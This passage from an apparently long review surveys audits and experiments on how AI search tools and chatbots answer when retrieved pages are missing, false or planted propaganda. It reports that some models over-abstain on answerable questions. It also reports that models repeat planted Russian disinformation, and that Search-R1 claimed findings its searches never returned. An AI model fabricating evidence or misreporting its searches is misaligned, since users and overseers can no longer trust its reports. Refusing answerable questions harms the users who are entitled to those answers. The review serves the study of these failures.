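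In the health audit, Google withheld an overview for only 129 of the 3,610 questions whose results the team captured, fewer than the 327 for which it showed an overview with no citation. Uncited overviews made up 6.4% of overviews on low-risk questions and 17.6% of those on high-risk ones. When the team looked only at shorter questions, uncited overviews were rarer, at 5.8%, and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

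NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has the longest record of chatbot audits. It asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and sorts the replies by whether they repeat the claim, refute it or give no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. NewsGuard (2025) reports the results for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports those for July.

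| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

(The two August figures in the last column are what remains after subtracting the other two.)

NewsGuard's headline finding was that the rate of false information had nearly doubled, but the chatbots were also answering more questions. Coverage rose from 69% to 100%, while selective accuracy fell from about 74% (51 out of 69) to 65%, so people got more correct answers as well as more false ones. If the chatbots handled the other questions just as they did in 2024, they got 14 right and 17 wrong out of every 31 questions they stopped declining. This estimate is rough because NewsGuard tests claims that are in the news at the time, and the rate of false answers also jumped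 from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025.

NewsGuard links the change to web search. Chatbots that once cited their training cutoff date or refused to discuss a sensitive subject began to answer from pages they found. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies had given the chatbots web access that year and had also updated them to answer more prompts. The audit can't separate the effects of these two changes, so it doesn't establish that retrieval alone ended the refusals.

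The changes also affected products differently. The Decoder reports that Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude repeated false claims least often in August 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at about 17%.

NewsGuard's scoring gives companies little reason to restore refusals. Its "fail rate" adds non-responses to false claims, so a chatbot that says it cannot verify a story scores no better than one that repeats it. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe et al., 2025) reports fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but these include non-responses and so are not rates of false answers. For January 2026, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for false claims alone. That is lower than in August 2025 but well above the 18% of August 2024, when the chatbots declined almost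 a third of the prompts.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify and cite news articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that together they answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" or "might" when they were wrong.

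The articles existed, so a data void can't explain these errors. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, which could have left a tool without the page it needed, but the tool should then have said that it couldn't find the article. Social Media Today quotes the finding that chatbots sometimes declined to answer, or answered incorrectly, when the publisher had allowed them access. They also often supplied information from publishers that had blocked them.

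### Planted falsehoods or missing facts

NewsGuard thinks propagandists cause much of the trouble by planting false stories where chatbots will find them. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises a 2024 test in which NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each about false Russian stories. Of the 570 replies, 152 repeated the story and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, almost a third in total. The chatbots refuted the story 245 times and refused to respond 144 times. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim from a Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516.

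*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, offers a different explanation. The study tested chatbots under controlled conditions with prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, and repeated the prompts to see how much the answers varied by chance. Some answers referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Two possible causes were "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with material so that language models will pick it up, and data voids, which are gaps in information. This small study found little evidence of grooming and concluded that the references reflected data voids.

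NewsGuard's design can show how often chatbots repeat a planted story, but not whether they repeat it because it was planted. Testing that would require a comparison with similar false stories that nobody had promoted. The Harvard study tests the cause more directly, but its small set of prompts could easily miss a campaign that works on only a few subjects.

The two explanations also overlap. If someone publishes an invented remark by a Moldovan politician, at first no reliable page refutes it, so the false page has no competition. NewsGuard's June 2025 report makes a similar point about fast-moving news, where false claims spread before there is accurate reporting for a chatbot to find. The remedies differ, however. Blocking known propaganda sites would help against planting, but a void would remain until someone published a reliable page or the system learned to say that it had found none.

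Both explanations concern what is on the web and leave open whether the generator could have done better with the same pages. A July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard offers some evidence. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. NPR checked whether each answer opened by correcting the story, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

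The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo did so less often, but still in a majority of cases overall. NPR also checked ordinary search results, counting a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search results failed more often than the chatbots but less often than the AI summaries. Some summaries therefore probably repeated a story even though a relevant link on the first page didn't. The comparison is imperfect because NPR included the Russian search engine Yandex in the search results but not in the summaries, and because an AI summary can draw on pages that are not among the first results.

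In some answers, the chatbots flagged weak sourcing. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Meta AI handled a similar problem badly, repeating a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally and attributing it to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

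Google told NPR that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the queries were rare. Google's overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing showed a summary for fewer than half. Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft. Microsoft can evidently withhold an answer once someone points out a problem, but this doesn't help with false stories that no one has reported yet.

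### What outsiders cannot see

Few audits sort their questions by how much reliable material exists. Xu and colleagues warn that trending queries may not represent rarer searches, where Google says the problems occur. Every SimpleQA question has a known answer, and HealthBench covers problems that doctors routinely handle. The best evidence on the effect of thin sources may be a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, which NPR describes. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports the providers' explanation, although a model that detected the shortage of reliable sources could have declined to answer.

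The auditors also can't see the text that the system retrieved. Webb says that Oumi had to assume what text Google gave Gemini, and that the system may use other parts of the cited pages or sources it never shows. If no cited page mentions a claim, Gemini may have made it up, drawn it from training data, or taken it from a page that Google didn't cite. Each of these problems needs a different fix, but auditors can't tell them apart. Agnoli and colleagues say they would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to distinguish between their own explanations.

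Searching again later doesn't recover the missing evidence. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set of pages. They ask Google to let independent researchers audit the system or to share its data. If the access or data included the passages behind each overview, auditors could check whether the evidence was sufficient and how Gemini used it.

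## Experiments in which the retrieved pages do not contain the answer

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in an audit, researchers choose which passages the model receives. They could ask a model the Harnby question with the walker's blog, which gives a year for the last crossing, then with only the three pages that give no year, and then with no pages. Because the question stays the same, any consistent change in the answers comes from the passages.

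Researchers need to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model abstained or guessed. Suppose that, over many questions, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% when the useful page is removed. If the model abstains on the questions it used to get right, it has detected that the evidence is missing. If it answers them wrongly, the thin evidence explains the errors but doesn't explain why the model answered instead of abstaining.

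### How the Sufficient Context study sorted its passages

Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to sort passages from a search system or a dataset into sufficient and insufficient. They gave the model the question and the passages but not the correct answer. They instructed it to write out the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any about hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and answer them in turn before outputting 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

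The instructions include one worked example, a question about the year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passages name the British Railways Board as the publisher and elsewhere list its years of operation as 1963 to 2001. Together these facts are sufficient, although no single sentence answers the question.

People labelled 115 difficult cases by hand to check this automatic rater. In many of them, the passages mentioned the person or thing in the question but didn't answer the question. The rater agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases, or all but about eight. Without the worked example, it agreed in 87%. A cruder method, which searched the passages for the known correct answer, agreed in 81%.

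The team then applied the rater to three public sets of questions. FreshQA has questions about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, and the rater labeled 77.4% of its contexts sufficient. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain many questions that require facts from several passages. MuSiQue supplies the passages along with the questions, but the rater labeled 55.4% of its contexts insufficient. Some of those labels may be mistakes, since the rater can easily fail to follow a chain of up to four facts.

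### Results with sufficient, insufficient and no context

The cleanest results come from the 115 cases that people labelled, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
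| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Each of these models declined to answer more often when the context was insufficient, by 43 to 68 percentage points. Still, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 21 of the 52 questions wrongly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost never erred when the passages were sufficient, answered 19 wrongly.

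Joren and colleagues report worse results on the larger datasets, where models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined when the context was insufficient, especially if the question required several facts. Perhaps a passage with two of three needed facts looks more like an answer than a passage with none.

The left half of the table also bears on the providers' explanation, because the models got between 3% and 25% of the questions wrong even when the context was sufficient. On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each missed about one in six of these questions. Some of the answers were marked wrong because the passages disagreed with the dataset's answer key, but in other cases the model had the facts and failed to combine them, which better web pages wouldn't have fixed.

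The study's best-known finding is that retrieval can make models decline fewer questions than they do with no context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. These percentages include questions for which the passages supplied the answer, so part of the fall is desirable.

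Rashtchian and Juan give a more alarming figure for Gemma, whose wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. The 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those whose passages lacked enough information to answer them. If those questions were also harder, the comparison overstates the effect of the passages.

The instructions may also explain some of the rise. When the large models had passages, the prompt included an instruction to give "an accurate and concise answer" from the search results, but nothing about declining. The no-passage prompt that the team published for a smaller model, Mistral, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. If the large models received similar wording, they had explicit permission to decline only when they had no passages.

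### How useless passages produce wrong answers

Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context raises a model's confidence. A later paper, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), suggests a more specific explanation, that models draw on the irrelevant passages for their wrong answers. The researchers deleted the pages that answered a set of questions and let models search what was left. Of the models' wrong answers, 65% copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage. A model could give the bridge's date in an answer about the Harnby ferry in the same way.

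Useless passages can also cause a model to miss questions it could have answered correctly from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with its own document collection. The researchers removed every supporting document and left only irrelevant ones and near misses. Every model then solved fewer questions with search than from memory alone. The score counts only correct answers, so the models may have abstained on some of the questions they no longer solved. Still, a model that weighed failed searches properly should have kept most of what it knew.

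### How a model can be right without enough evidence

On the three larger datasets, the leading models answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions correctly even when the rater judged the context insufficient. One obvious reason is that the models had learned some of the answers in training. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no passages. The incomplete passages must also have helped, because some correct answers remained after the team excluded the questions that a model could answer without any passages.

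Joren and colleagues sorted by hand the cases in which a model answered correctly even though the passages had been rated insufficient. Some answers are easy to guess, such as which of two bands, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie, has more members. In other cases the passages supply most of the facts needed and the model fills in the rest. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Some questions are ambiguous, and the model picks the reading that matches the dataset's answer. Sometimes the rater was wrong to label the passages insufficient.

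Among the cases people labelled, only 8% to 23% of answers based on insufficient context were correct, so the 35% to 62% range may depend a good deal on the choice of questions. The team's abstention method also uses the model's confidence, so it doesn't automatically discard such answers.

### Newer models on invented companies

The models in the Sufficient Context study date from 2024. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, most of them from 2025, on questions about invented companies, products and people, which models cannot answer from parametric knowledge. The team wrote 54 questions in Japanese with supporting documents, then made a second version of each with only related but useless documents. This design is close to ideal because every question appears both with and without its evidence. Six further items contained contradictory or cut-off passages,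 bringing the number on which the model should decline to 60. The team also translated the whole set into English. It instructed the models to say so if they lacked evidence.

The table shows eight of the fifteen models. The over-abstention columns cover the 54 answerable questions.

| Model | Declined correctly, Japanese | Declined correctly, English | Over-abstention, Japanese | Over-abstention, English |
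|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.0% | 91.7% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76.7% | 81.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining when evidence was missing. In English, it declined 58 of the 60 questions it should have declined, but also 20 of the 54 it could have answered. GPT-5 declined 56 and 5 respectively, so it was better at telling the two groups apart. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both groups, which Itai and colleagues attribute to weak reasoning. A model that can't work out an answer from the documents may decline for that reason alone.

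Long tables caused even capable models to abstain too often. When a table exceeded the length limit, the team split it into pieces and shuffled them, as a real retrieval system might. Models then often declined to answer, even though they had every piece.

With 54 questions, one answer changes the over-abstention rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between Claude's rates on Japanese and English versions of the same questions also suggests that wording and language matter a lot.

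Researchers tested models on passages without the answer before they began studying whether retrieved passages are sufficient. Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, RGB, included a "negative rejection" task, in which the passages contain no evidence for an answer and the model should refuse. NoMIRACL, another early benchmark, tested models in 18 languages on passages that human assessors had judged irrelevant. It also measured how often models failed to recognise a relevant passage, an early check for over-abstention.

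### Questions that no page can answer

In those tests the model works only with the passages it is given. Many current products let the model search again, and when a question has no answer, the model has no natural place to stop. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without search. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Some asked about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and others assumed something false, such as how many eggs tigers lay. A third group left out essential information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state.

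Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues conclude from this 12.8% relative drop that search harms abstention.

That conclusion depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without that model, the average fall is about 2.5 percentage points, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. A language model did the scoring and agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, so a difference this small deserves caution. More strikingly, the other eight models failed to decline almost half of the unanswerable questions even before they searched, and searching changed that little.

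Longer searches seemed to reduce abstention somewhat. When OpenAI's o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept falling. Abstention also varied with the source of the pages. Six models correctly declined to answer 50.2% of the time when they searched a recent copy of Wikipedia, 46.5% when they searched the web, and 50.1% when they searched a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia. The rate may have been higher with the noisy collection than with the web because results that are bad throughout are easier to recognize as unreliable than a mixture.

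Some retrieved pages state explicitly that a question has no known answer. Xie and colleagues used a model to sort the pages retrieved for the unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when all the pages indicated there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all the pages seemed to support one.

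This apparently strong effect may not come from the pages alone, because the questions differ too. A model may recognise a famous unsolved problem even without pages that describe it as unsolved. So the team also planted ten artificial documents of this kind for every question, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The planted pages may have ranked too low to reach the models, or the ordinary pages may have outnumbered them, so the test doesn't show what a model would do with such a page at the top of its results.

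These pages made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. A true data void would probably have fewer, because people rarely publish a page to say that a minor fact, such as the closing date of a village ferry, is missing from the web.

### When the search itself comes back empty

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if they are all poor. Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens when it reports a failed search instead. They used search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. The 557 questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each agent answered every question once with the full Wikipedia index and once with the pages that held the answer deleted. When the pages were missing, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual,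 an empty list, or a short message that it had found no reliable results.

The table gives the share of questions that agents declined after the deletion, averaged over the two datasets and rounded.

| Agent | Irrelevant passages | Empty list | Message that nothing reliable was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 91% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 49% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
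| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | not tested | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Qwen3-8B nearly always declined to answer when the search returned an empty list, but when the search returned pages without the answer, it behaved as if the search had succeeded. Always returning ten results therefore leads a model like this to guess, and a search engine that could indicate that it had found no answer would prevent most of the guessing.

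The two largest Claude models hardly reacted to the tool's message that the evidence was missing. They answered from memory, and Opus 5.5 was right about 45% of the time and wrong about 47% of the time after the message. (Answers had to match an answer key exactly, so the true share of wrong answers is probably lower.) Given the message, the models didn't need help detecting that the evidence was missing. The instructions allowed them to reply "unknown" but didn't forbid answers from memory, and they apparently treated an unsupported answer as better than none. Claude also often searched for the answer it already suspected.

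Search-R1, a small model trained to use a search engine, kept searching. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, it then reported findings that its searches had not returned. After receiving four messages that the search had found nothing, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. That is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it.

In other tests of search agents, abstention also depended only loosely on whether the evidence was available. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the main evidence was missing from the index than when it was there. The agents often failed to retrieve evidence that was in the index, which may have made the two conditions more similar in practice.

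Abstention can also depend on what someone said before the search. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares models given evidence too weak to settle a claim. Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often when an earlier reply in the conversation had stated the claim confidently. OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often when the user was insistent. Pressure may not fully explain that increase, because the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counts as an abstention. Nemotron almost never abstained, regardless of what anyone had said.

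### How far the laboratory is from a data void

Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly every question it should have in one experiment, while Sonnet 5.5 declined almost none in another. The models and their instructions differed, but the questions probably explain much of the contrast. Itai and colleagues asked about companies they had invented, so no model could have the answers in memory. Chandradevan and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, which were very likely in the models' training data. An obscure question on the real web falls somewhere in between, since the model may have learned related facts but not the answer.

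The choice of questions also limits the results. Chandradevan and colleagues kept only 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions, to be sure that the deletion removed the answer. They dropped every question whose answer was a year or another number, which would have excluded the Harnby question. Xie and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from existing test sets and warn that real users may ask different ones. An ambiguous question about Georgia calls for a clarifying question, and asking one is a different skill from noticing thin evidence.

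Most of these tests also require a short answer, such as a name or a place. A partial answer that says what is missing would usually get no credit for the part it gets right. Joren and colleagues acknowledge leaving out summaries, where it's harder to say what sufficient context would be. For example, if someone asks for a summary of reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, the pages may contain reviews but not the hotels' star ratings.

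Deletion tests differ most from real data voids in the pages that remain. When researchers delete a Wikipedia article, the neighbouring articles are still mostly accurate accounts of other things. A data void on the web attracts automatically generated pages, jokes and marketing, some of which state a false answer outright. Deletion tests therefore tend to make a model look better than it would in a real data void. The model may have learned the deleted fact in training, which would be unlikely if the fact had never been online, and the retrieved pages seldom state a false answer.

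## Experiments in which the retrieved pages are false, conflicting or unreliable

A model could detect that evidence is missing, but a false page supplies the person, place or year the question asks for. Such a page, like the walker's blog about the ferry, counts as sufficient context, so a system that abstained only when its context was insufficient would still repeat the mistake.

### A wrong founding date

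Suppose Harnby also has a small museum, which opened in 1974. The only page that gives an opening date is on a day-trip website, whose author swapped two digits and wrote 1947. A search system could run the checks below before it answers a question about the date. The last column gives the results after two other travel sites have copied the page.

| Check | What it examines | With one page | After two sites copy it |
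|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the page is about the museum's opening | Pass | Pass |
| Sufficiency | Whether the page contains a definite answer | Pass: 1947 | Pass: 1947 |
| Agreement | Whether the pages give the same answer | No conflict, but nothing to compare | Pass: three pages agree |
| Reliability | Whether the source is likely to know | Doubtful: no named author, no references | Still doubtful |

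Only the reliability check gives the system a lasting reason to abstain, but it can't supply the right year. The system could decline to answer, or it could report that a day-trip website gives 1947 and that the search found no confirmation. Obscure websites are often right about such things, so a system that ignored them all would lose many correct answers. Better sources can also be wrong, since the museum's own volunteers could mistype the year.

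### What makes a page persuasive

Early work on this question considered a page's text but not its publisher. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, then recorded which one its answer matched. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer matched it.

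Relevance to the question mattered most. Paragraphs won noticeably more often when the researchers just added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. This preference would favour a page written to match a popular search over a careful one that mentions the answer in passing.

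The models date from 2023, and relevance predicted the win rate less well for GPT-4 than for the other models. Wan and colleagues also didn't show the models the pages' web addresses or publication dates. In some conflicts, both pages were correct. One page placed coral snakes in Africa and another placed them in the southern United States, because the first was about Old World species.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source of a claim alone affects which answer a model favours. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) two tables about an invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies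 and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

That ranking is a sensible first guess, but the newspapers in the test were invented and had no record of accuracy. Their plausible names alone gave them extra weight. This may help explain how a fictional company's polished website could pass as evidence in the case ProPublica reported.

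The same study tested abstention. Without source names, there was no basis for choosing between the two tables, so the right response was "Can't be answered", an option the researchers had added. Most models assigned that option a probability below 50%. OLMo-2 32B assigned it 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B assigned it 59.4%. Adding the source names changed these figures little for most models.

Precise numbers can also make a source more persuasive, even when the numbers are impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a reasonable method but reported a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. These impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

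When they reviewed that source's claim alone, all six models detected the impossible margin in at least 95% of cases. In the thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" in its written reasoning but still gave the source "significant weight". It estimated retention at 52–55%, close to that source's figure of 49%, although the other sources put it at about 82%.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to verify the statistics produce only blanket scepticism, because they also reduced the influence of valid statistics. But the results suggest that some models were more selective. Reliance was measured on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the dissenting one. A checklist of specific statistical tests lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. However, the checklist named the exact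 flaw to look for, which a search product could rarely do.

### Recognising a weak source and acting on it

The museum example closely resembles a test in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy) by Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025). They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had a model write about them in the style of various websites. In one task, the model being tested received 15 irrelevant pages and one untrustworthy document that answered the question, such as fan fiction that mentions an agency's budget. Its instructions were to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to abstain if unsure. In another task, it also received a reliable document with a slightly different answer.

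The table shows how often models failed when given fan fiction. A model given only fan fiction failed if it didn't abstain. When it was also given an encyclopedia article, it failed if it didn't give the encyclopedia's answer.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction and an encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% |
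| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction, so it could evidently tell them apart. But when it had only the fan fiction, it almost never declined to answer. These models seem much more ready to use a source's reliability to choose between answers than to decide whether to answer. In a data void there is often no better page to choose, so failing to abstain is the more damaging weakness.

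The models did worse on summaries, the format AI Overviews use, than on short answers. Even with the encyclopedia article available, o3 included material from the fan fiction in 48.7% of its summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a statement that fan fiction is not a factual source, but it then described a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The documents were imitations with web addresses, and the models sometimes suspected that the facts were invented. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore also paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable news sites and planted a conflicting detail in each pair. Failure rates rose to 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because two news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia and a story. But Gemini rarely repeated the unreliable article's detail. It replied "I don't know" in 22%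 of cases, and these replies counted as failures.

Newer models vary widely in how much a source's record affects their answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate question, had it choose between the two claims. They then swapped the records and left everything else unchanged. A shift of 100 percentage points in the model's choices after the swap means that it always chose the claim from the source with the better record.

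| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B didn't use this information when choosing an answer. GPT-6 Sol used it fully, so a model can do this at least when the scenario states reliability in numbers. Web pages don't come with a count of past errors, so a search system would have to estimate their reliability first.

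The effect of timing also differed between models. GPT-6 Sol's choice shifted by 99.8 points depending on when the reported events happened, and hardly at all depending on the order of the reports in the text. Qwen3.5-27B's choice shifted by 52.3 points with the time, but also by 43.7 points with the order, which should be irrelevant. These were times of events inside a story, so the result doesn't show how models treat the publication date of a web page.

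Wording can strengthen a model's weak response to source reliability. Restating the relevant facts, including each source's record, raised Qwen3.5-27B's shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

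### Conflicting search results

Conflicts between sources are plain in laboratory scenarios but often hard to spot in search results. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that lead a search engine to return outdated, misleading or unhelpful pages. The hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. The team kept a question in this set only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. A larger set, Seal-Hard, adds questions that did not meet that standard, for a total of 254.

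With ChatGPT's search, o3 answered 14.4% of the Seal-0 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 43.2%. Because the team chose questions that earlier models got wrong, these scores are a poor guide to accuracy in everyday searches. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 Seal-Hard questions, compared with 28.0% for o3.

Search sometimes made answers worse. Adding Google results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt lowered its accuracy on Seal-Hard from 22.4% to 11.0%. Its accuracy rose slightly on questions about 2025 but fell 17.7 points on questions whose answers never change, so the results must have led it to get questions wrong that it could have answered correctly from its training. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 63.8% when it used ChatGPT's own search.

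Misleading results didn't always lower accuracy more than useless ones. On Seal-Hard, o3 answered 34.7% of questions correctly when the search was expected to return both correct and misleading answers, and 30.0% when it was expected to return no correct answer. Mixed results do at least contain the right answer. Abstentions count as wrong answers in these scores, so we can't tell from them which kind of result led to more false claims.

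Later scores on Seal-0 are mostly hard to compare. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports 26.6% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. The score rose to 38.7% with automatically developed search routines, including one that required the agent to check several sources before settling on an answer. The leaderboard site Wizwand listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 42.5% and Kimi K2.6 at 42%. Another leaderboard, LLM Stats' *Seal-0*, gives 57.4% for the older Kimi K2.5. Differences in search tools and settings are a likelier explanation for that 15-point gap than a decline between versions. The questions have also been public since 2025, and an agent could find the answers online.

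*DRNOISE* (2026) measured the effect of a false page on search agents more cleanly, by adding one to a collection that already supported the right answer. GPT-5.4 solved 81.7% of the tasks with the original documents, but 15.7% after a single misleading document was added. Accuracy fell to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and to 1.0% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5.

Most of the new errors matched the answer in the misleading document. GPT-5.4 switched to that answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had previously solved. It had found the right answer in the original records and those records were still available, so a shortage of good sources can't explain the change. The result seems to contradict the SMeL Test, where models usually favoured the reliable document. One likely reason for the difference is that the SMeL Test labelled its bad sources with addresses such as fanfiction.net, which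 made them easy to dismiss.

### Agreement among pages that copy one another

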